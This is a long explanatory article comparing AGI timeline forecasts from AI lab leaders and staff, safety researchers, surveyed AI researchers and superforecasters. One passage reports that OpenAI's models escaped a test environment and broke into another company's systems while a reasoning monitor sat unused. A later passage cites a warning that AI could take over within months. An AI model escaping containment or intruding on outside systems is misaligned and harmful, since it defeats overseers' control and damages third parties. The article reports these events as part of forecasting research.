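Employees may also have signed because their colleagues or managers had. The statement doesn't show how many people declined to sign or never saw it, so the share of lab staff who agree with it is unknown. It is good evidence that many people inside the labs think automated AI research is close enough to prepare for, but little evidence of when they expect AGI.

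### Inside knowledge or financial interest?

Leaders and staff at the labs see models before anyone else does, which is one reason to trust their dates. When TIME published its story in August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released a frontier model for nearly two months, according to 爱范儿. But OpenAI had shown the magazine's reporter 16 agents working together on a research-level mathematics problem. This early access may become a bigger advantage. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research to themselves, mainly to avoid helping competitors and to save computing power. Only four expected companies to release them publicly.

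So far, however, insiders seem to see new models only months before the public does. OpenAI released Astra about a week after the TIME story appeared. If unreleased models were the main reason for the labs' short timelines, well-informed outsiders should move most of the way towards the same dates soon after each release. An early look at a model could easily explain a difference between 2030 and 2031, but is much less likely to explain one between 2030 and 2050, unless insiders have seen signs of a lasting change in the speed of progress.

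Several people in the interview study described a different kind of inside knowledge, gained from seeing at work the progress that outsiders can only look up. A former lab researcher said that people at the labs remember what AI could do two and four years ago, along with the objections raised at the time, which "just turned out to be false".

Insiders can also underestimate their own models, at least in private. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI already had a tool that could have given warning by monitoring the models' reasoning, but had not switched it on because it underestimated what the models could do.

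The labs' financial interests are the reason to distrust their dates. After Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, Futurism pointed out that such forecasts suit a company that needs ever more funding and computing power. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. 爱范儿 reported that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said in September that he had no timeline for doing so.

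A financial interest is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how many years to add to a forecast, and it explains some statements better than others. Hassabis has less need than Altman to impress outside investors, because Google pays for DeepMind, yet he moved his date closer twice in 2026. He still has some interest in impressing them, since Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May. The lab researchers in the interview study were anonymous, so they had little to gain from exaggerating, but most of them also saw a clear path. They may have been unusually optimistic to begin with, as some participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs.

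It is also not obvious that a company would invent short timelines to ask for limits on its own work. In December Altman said that governments will need to limit how fast AI can improve itself, a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". His warning could be sincere and also promotional, since calling a technology dangerously powerful is a way to advertise it.

Academics have their own incentives to favour later dates. One PhD student in the study said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people assume anyone who doesn't criticise an idea doesn't know enough about it. If the labs' dates need adjusting for incentives, the academics' dates probably do too.

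Former lab staff have seen the technology from the inside but no longer depend on a lab for their salary, so their views partly test whether inside knowledge or financial interest explains the labs' confidence. They should agree with current staff if the explanation is knowledge, and be more doubtful if it is financial interest. The four former lab researchers in the study had mixed views on how clear the path to automated AI research is. Four people are too few to settle this, and some may still own shares or have left because they had stopped believing in short timelines.

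Engineers who use these models every day but don't work for the companies that train them would be a better comparison. There is very little evidence about what they think. The November 2025 poll of founders and investors included some engineers but did not report their answers separately, and Field and colleagues interviewed only three people from the rest of the industry. The common claim that technologists expect AGI by 2030 therefore rests mostly on the views of the leaders of a few companies.

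## AI safety researchers: most likely in the early 2030s

Safety researchers have given much more precise dates than investors or lab staff. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. The organisers defined AGI, asked for dates with probabilities and published the spread of answers. About half of the 59 people who agreed to share their answers thought the date by which AGI was 50% likely to arrive fell between 2031 and 2035. Several well-known forecasters in the field have since moved their dates earlier, especially after new evidence in November 2026.

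### What the summit's attendees expected

The organisers define AGI as AI, whether one system or several together, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so if machines could do an accountant's job better and more cheaply, it would count even if every firm kept its accountants. Because the definition is tied to the 2025 economy, new kinds of work don't change the threshold.

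Thirteen of the 59 gave a 50% date of 2030 or earlier, 30 gave one from 2031 to 2035, and 16 gave a later one. The 50% dates ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. The 25% dates ranged from 2026 to 2040, but half of them fell between 2028 and 2031.

Nearly four in five of these researchers did not expect AGI by 2030, although they worry about AI more than almost anyone. The typical respondent still gave it a one in four chance of arriving by then, which is high enough to justify urgent precautions.

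The safety leaders' dates are also later than those of several people who run AI companies, and some safety researchers have argued that the companies' dates are too early. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but argues that it is unlikely to come true. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the field's best-known forecasters, commented on the post or discussed it with its author.

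Several respondents said that including physical jobs had pushed their dates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

Earlier AGI dates are only weakly linked to higher estimates of existential risk. The correlation is −0.25, so differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. In a random sample of 59 people, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong slightly more than one time in twenty. A weak link is not surprising, because the risk question covered the period to 2100 and even the respondent with the latest date expected AGI 55 years before then. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today.

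### Who was invited, and who becomes a safety leader

When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the summit drew on one cluster of opinion, which he guessed represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, give them essays by central members of the group, poll them, and present the result as what the field's leaders think.

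The organisers accepted that the guest list was selective and considered this fair for an event about existential risk, but they disputed the second part. They had recommended some essays at first, but attendees' votes soon decided which were most prominent, and some of the original recommendations did badly. They also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays, though they lacked full data. The disputed essays were mainly about the danger of people using AI to seize power. These essays could easily have changed answers about where to spend money, but it is harder to see why they would have changed anyone's date for AGI.

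Another commenter listed five camps that the summit might have missed, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The guest list could have biased the median in either direction, since more academics might have made it later and more people close to Anthropic might have made it earlier.

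The other selection effect is that people who think AGI is far away seldom choose to work on AI safety. Its influence on the results is easier to predict. A third commenter, who raised it, added that people who worry mainly about AI's current harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. This makes the summit's median earlier than it would be among everyone who studies the dangers of AI. The size of the difference can't be determined from the survey, which did not include people who chose other careers.

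Lifland once tried to correct for this effect in his own forecast. In 2021 he gave 2060 as his 50% date for AI with transformative effects, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were selected for short timelines. In 2022 he moved the date to 2050 after models improved much faster than he had expected on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. By the end of 2024 his date was 2032. He was right that the group was selected for short timelines, but its forecasts could still be accurate, and he probably discounted them too much.

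### Polls on the forums

Less formal polls give a rough idea of what people outside the leadership think. In one on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median date for AGI was 2035, two years later than the summit's, and about 15% of respondents expected AGI by 2030. On LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, the median was 2030. But LessWrong users expected the singularity later than Effective Altruism Forum users did, in 2040 compared with about 2038, so their earlier date for AGI does not seem to come from expecting everything to happen sooner.

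These polls are much weaker evidence than the summit survey. Anyone who saw them could vote, and related polls in the same series on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 39 votes at most. They also show that comparing medians can mislead. The forum's pollster also asked when AI would make the world "crazy", with effects such as mass unemployment and protests. The median date for this was about a year after the median date for AGI, but matching each person's two answers gave a gap of about three years.

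The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The forecasts came from a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, which many safety-minded people entered.

### The authors of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project has published the most widely reported forecasts from safety researchers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but added in a note in November 2025 that their medians were somewhat later.

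The difference between a most likely year and a median can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%. The median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

The group also forecasts several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

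- An **automated coder** is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.
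- **Superintelligence** comes last and is far beyond human ability.

The group's definition of AGI is stricter than the summit's in requiring it to match top experts, but looser in not requiring it to do physical work.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new median, or with the output of a new model. All four also attributed a date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's assumptions.

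The papers were right that Kokotajlo's date had moved later. His 50% date for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 by January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. His 50% date had previously moved decades earlier, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, according to the group's reconstruction.

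The table gives the two forecasters' 50% dates since *AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate because they come from the group's statement that both forecasters' dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
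| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Between January and August, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder about two years earlier. Comparing his January date for AGI with his August date for an automated coder would wrongly suggest a shift of three years.

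Part of the shift to later dates in 2025 came from corrections to the group's model. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) shows that one version first gave Lifland a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. A revision a month later gave 2029 and moved the upper end of the 80% range from 2039 to 2052. Lifland had already set his own date at 2030, later than the models' dates, to allow for factors they might have left out.

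The dates moved earlier again in 2026 because coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both forecasters had assumed that this length doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder must be. He had thought it would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced the task length to one year.

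### How the group turns a trend into a date

Task length is a flawed basis for forecasts because nobody knows how long the tasks AI can complete would have to be for it to replace a company's engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore put more weight on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, and an uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast.

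The simplest version of the method assumes that the benefit, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guess in August 2026 was an uplift of 2, so the benefit was 1. He estimated that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a benefit of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until May 2028.

The starting point is very uncertain. Answers in an internal survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The starting point affects the result less than the doubling time does. Starting at 1.2 instead of 2 delays the result by about a year, to May 2029, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it to early 2030.

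The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from task length. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. In a footnote, the group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards assumptions that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results first.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the model from Kokotajlo's group, which had 33 parameters. One parameter describes whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032, which is much closer to the summit's median than to Kokotajlo's dates. The August update to the group's model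 reduced this sensitivity by relying less on task length.

Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, colleagues who share a model, disagree. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed much of the gap that the model doesn't explain to "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo finds it natural that progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explicitly allows for this kind of judgement, on the grounds that a forecaster has to weigh many arguments that no model includes, such as whether today's AI lacks original thought. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the disagreement by checking the calculations. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked which milestones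 would resolve it, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning", and one of the authors said it was causing him "increasing" angst and that they should discuss it more.

### Did other forecasters move too?

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks how named forecasters changed their dates between 2023 and April 2026. FutureSearch used one definition as far as it could: most purely cognitive work can be automated better, faster and more cheaply than people can do it. It admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

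Most of the forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier between 2023 and 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the highly rated forecaster Peter Wildeford and the forecasting website Metaculus then moved theirs later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The tracker is useful because it follows the same people over time. Selection may explain why a group starts with early dates, but it does not easily explain why some members later move their dates earlier and others move them later. Many of the forecasters read each other's work, and all were reacting to the same few models, so their views were not independent. FutureSearch included people who had published at least two precise forecasts, which favours those who think the question is urgent enough to keep revisiting. Some of them, such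 as Amodei and Hassabis, run AI companies and are not safety researchers in the usual sense.

FutureSearch also has a stake in the debate, since three of its forecasters contributed to *AI 2027*. Its *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives superhuman coders a significant chance of arriving soon, though a smaller one than *AI 2027* does.

The repeated reversals suggest that forecasters react strongly to recent news. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to predict an earlier date in three months should adopt that date now.

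A researcher can also be impressed by progress without thinking AGI is imminent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The results of these tasks are easy to check, and the work needs few new ideas. For success nine times out of ten, it predicts a task length closer to hours or days. Many ordinary jobs involve work that is much harder to check.

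### The shift in November 2026

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

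Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give AGI, as they define it, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

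They extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave a date between July and September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Using Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and using its employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date was February 2027.

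Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Outsiders cannot check much of that data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

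How soon AGI arrives depends heavily on whether faster AI research leads to AI that speeds up research even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. If computing power or slow experiments hold researchers back instead, progress could stay at twice its old speed, which would still bring AGI closer, but by much less.

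Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that many of them should have changed their estimates months earlier, when the labs were already describing how fast they were progressing. He also reports a warning from the safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within six to 12 months, which is a possible consequence of advanced AI rather than Christiano's 50% date for AGI.

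The summit's attendees answered its survey nine months before METR's assessment, and no newer survey of them seems to be public. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 50% dates for AGI, the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, were on either side of the summit's median of 2033. If the attendees have since moved as far as those two, most now expect AGI by 2030. They may well have moved less, because faster AI research does not immediately produce the robots that the summit's definition requires. The summit's question also did not tell them to assume that development would continue at full speed, so a safety leader who thought governments or companies would probably impose a long pause could accept everything in the November update about the technology and still give a date in the 2030s.

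## AI researchers at large and trained forecasters: decades more likely than years

Most AI researchers work neither on safety nor at a frontier lab, and as a group they give later dates for AGI, as do most surveyed superforecasters. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group put the chance of that at 80%. An older survey of published researchers and an older forecasting tournament show how far these groups have moved since 2022.

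### The expert panel of spring 2026

Only a minority of LEAP's experts build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 AI industry professionals. The four groups' forecasts differed little in the panel's first three rounds, so the large share of economists and policy researchers probably doesn't skew the results much.

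The Forecasting Research Institute told panellists to count a system as AGI only if customers can buy access to it and running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. This applies to every mainly non-physical occupation in every sector.

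The word "every" makes this a high bar. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were only an average film editor. A system that met both conditions would also not count until the lab that owned it sold access. The definition is lenient in other respects. It requires no robots, and a task that takes $100 of an analyst's time could cost up to $500 in computing. The safety leaders who gave a median of 2033 had to include physical jobs and assume that machines would be cheaper than people, but they could leave out a tenth of all roles. Neither definition is clearly stricter overall, so the wording does not obviously explain why the panel's date is 17 years later.

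Panellists who expect AGI around mid-century may still expect AI to have large effects before then. The institute also asked the panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore see about a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040.

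That was the first question the institute had repeated, so the answers also show how quickly panellists change their minds. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 moved by no more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from ranking AI with credit cards to ranking it with electricity. No earlier answers to the AGI question exist, so the panel's trend on AGI is unknown. The panel answered before the events that led several safety researchers to revise their forecasts in November.

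One of the panel's earlier results seems to conflict with the 2050 date. In 2025, the experts put "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, at 23% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Yet the panel's 2026 answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario is not identical to AGI, but much of the conflict probably comes from how the institute asked the question. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best of three descriptions, and the institute treated that share as a probability. An expert who was sure that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

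Panellists also explain their forecasts, and their reasons reveal disagreements that the medians don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to improve enough for companies to greatly increase their revenue without hiring more people. The first group could expect investment to collapse and progress to slow as a result, while the second could expect revenue from each improvement to fund the next.

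Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the early forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of AGI dates, the typical panellist is very unsure when AGI will arrive, and some of the others expect quite different dates. They also note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

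### Published researchers in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the largest survey to ask published AI researchers for timeline estimates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the survey, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. All of them had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. A similar survey in 2022 had 738 respondents from two of the conferences.

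About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. A low response rate is a problem if the people who reply have unusual views, so the team compared groups of researchers and found that most responded at similar rates. This makes an imbalance in, for example, specialties less likely, but people with strong opinions about AI's future may still have been more willing to take the survey.

The researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Like the safety leaders, they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition is broader than the LEAP panel's because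 it includes every physical task.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers to show how their probability of HLMI rose over time, then averaged the curves of all 1,714 people who had answered the question. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The median of the respondents' own 50% dates may be different, although people often call 2047 the median researcher's date. A confident minority can also have a large effect on the early part of the curve. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine thought it impossible by then, the average for 2027 would be 10%, even though nobody had given that answer.

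The corresponding 50% year was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The larger sample probably does not explain the change, because researchers from the newly added conferences and the journal held similar views to those from the original two conferences.

The direction of the change is much more certain than the exact year, which depended heavily on how the team asked. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The team assigned people at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Yet the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, and the second within 34 years, or by about 2057. This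 is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers although its substance stays the same. Even the later estimate was nearer than the 37 years that the 2022 survey had found with both wordings combined, so researchers did expect HLMI sooner than before. The survey's estimate for the full automation of labour, a milestone that sounds almost identical to HLMI, was 2116.

In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The date estimated for "AI researchers" could therefore change if a surveyed conference attracted more researchers from one of these regions, even if no one changed their mind.

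These researchers differ from *AI 2027* partly because they expect slower progress after AI takes over research. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly right. But the median estimate was only 20% for a dramatic acceleration in worldwide progress within two years of HLMI, and 10% for AI vastly better than people in every profession by then.

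No later survey seems to have asked such a large group of published researchers for a date. In the summer of 2024, University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers whether AGI was inevitable. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% said it was and 24% disagreed. This result is compatible with almost any timeline, since someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2120 can both call it inevitable. The 24% who disagreed doubted a claim that several investors and lab leaders now treat as settled, although they answered before the first reasoning models appeared.

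The London team surveyed AI researchers in more than 90 countries to find out whether the few powerful voices that dominate public debate speak for researchers in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes that debate as dominated by extreme promises and threats. The researchers' main worries were different, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". This is consistent with a profession that does not expect AGI in a few years, but it is weak evidence, because researchers' main worries need not depend on when they expect AGI. A researcher could expect it by 2030 and still worry more about misinformation than extinction.

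Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their reason could be that they expect AGI soon, or that they dislike what today's systems are already doing.

### The tournament of 2022

The lowest well-known estimate for 2030 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted how likely various catastrophes were and tried to persuade one another. The institute and Rose Hadshar published the AGI forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The table shows each group's median probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence,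 would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among them | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Most of the experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. The 9% is the median of five people's answers, so a single different answer could have changed it noticeably. The superforecasters' 1% is somewhat more reliable, but it comes from about 30 people, fewer than half of the superforecasters who took part.

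A second question in the tournament described the technology directly, asking when a single system would pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of such a system by 2035.

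The answers were not very stable. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, participants took a survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the smaller group of superforecasters who answered the original question had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The experts' estimate fell from 45.5% by 2050 to 25% by 2070. The second definition may have been harder to meet, and many more people answered the survey than the original question. Participants also had no reward for accuracy in the survey and did not discuss their answers. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop, but the answers still varied too much to treat the 1% estimate for 2030 as accurate to within a point or two.

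Superforecasters have since moved towards much earlier dates. In 2022 they were more sceptical about AI than the experts, and the two groups disagreed more about it than about any other subject. By spring 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a date only three years earlier than the experts'. Their answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, roughly twice what the tournament's superforecasters had given for 2050. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions were different.

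### Why later dates could be right

Many of these forecasters have less to gain from predicting early dates than the people who run AI companies. A think-tank economist, for example, does not raise money by predicting AGI in 2028. Wladawsky-Berger quotes The Economist's remark that companies may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected technology executives of moving their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same distance away. Hassabis does not fit that description, because he moved his date closer during 2026. The panel is not fully independent either, since a fifth of the experts in its second round worked in industry.

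A second reason is that researchers have been trying to build general intelligence since the 1950s without success. One tournament team noted that many optimistic predictions over about 75 years had failed to allow for the difficulties. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in any of the past *n* years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, gives 70 years without AGI. By this rule, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4/75, or about 5%. The chance rises to 24/95, or about 25%, by 2050 and does not reach 50% until 2097.

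The same tournament team cited a more careful calculation of this type, which gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Both calculations are useful starting points because they show how much the case for an early date depends on specific evidence about today's AI, but they leave that evidence out, which makes them poor final answers. Laplace's rule would give the same result for 2030 if AI in 2026 were no better than it was in 1976. The LEAP panel gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, well above the 25% from Laplace's rule, so its members have allowed for a good deal of recent progress.

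The third reason is that AGI requires many abilities at once. Suppose it needs five more advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so someone who finds each advance likely should still bet against AGI by 2030. The answers that Grace and colleagues collected follow this pattern. The researchers they surveyed gave 33 of 39 specific tasks, including building a payment website and folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. But they put machines that could do every task 24 years away.

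The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the advances are independent. Larger models and more computing power have often improved many abilities together. If one source of progress delivers all five advances or none, the chance of getting all of them is close to 80%, and the list of unsolved parts gives much less reason to expect a delay. The tournament teams disagreed about this. Some members thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough, without a theoretical breakthrough. Others called current research "a dead end for AGI" or thought that progress would require a better understanding of the human mind. A team that mostly favoured later dates admitted that it "might drastically underestimate" what AI would soon achieve.

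### Have they thought about it?

Many respondents to these surveys may have given little thought to when AGI will arrive. A researcher who works on medical image analysis, for example, has no professional reason to study the question.

The 17-year gap between answers to the two wordings of the HLMI question suggests that many respondents had no settled view, since people with settled views should give much the same dates whether they fill in the years or the probabilities. People working out an answer on the spot look for hints, and may take the mention of 50 years in a question as a sign that this is a sensible period to consider. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the researchers' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

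Taking a median would fix the problem only if uninformed people were as likely to guess too early as too late. If most people who have not studied the question assume that anything so dramatic must be decades away, the median will reflect that assumption. The median could also be too early, since people who know about AGI only from the news may have absorbed company leaders' predictions.

The objection that respondents gave the questions little thought applies much less to the tournament and the panel. The superforecasters in 2022 had months to consider the questions, an incentive to be accurate and experts to argue with, but their median forecast for 2030 was 1%. LEAP's members answer questions about AI every month, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of reasons they had written. Lack of thought therefore cannot fully explain the late dates.

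A reply to the reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, however, discounts the superforecasters of 2022 partly because they did not seem to know much about AI and made their forecasts before ChatGPT. They were also badly wrong about computing power. Hadshar and the institute had entered some of their estimates into a model by Ajeya Cotra that predicts when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for transformative AI. It gave probabilities of about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, close to the superforecasters' direct answers. But since the superforecasters were wrong about computing power, the estimates entered into the model may have been wrong too, in which case the agreement does little to support their dates.

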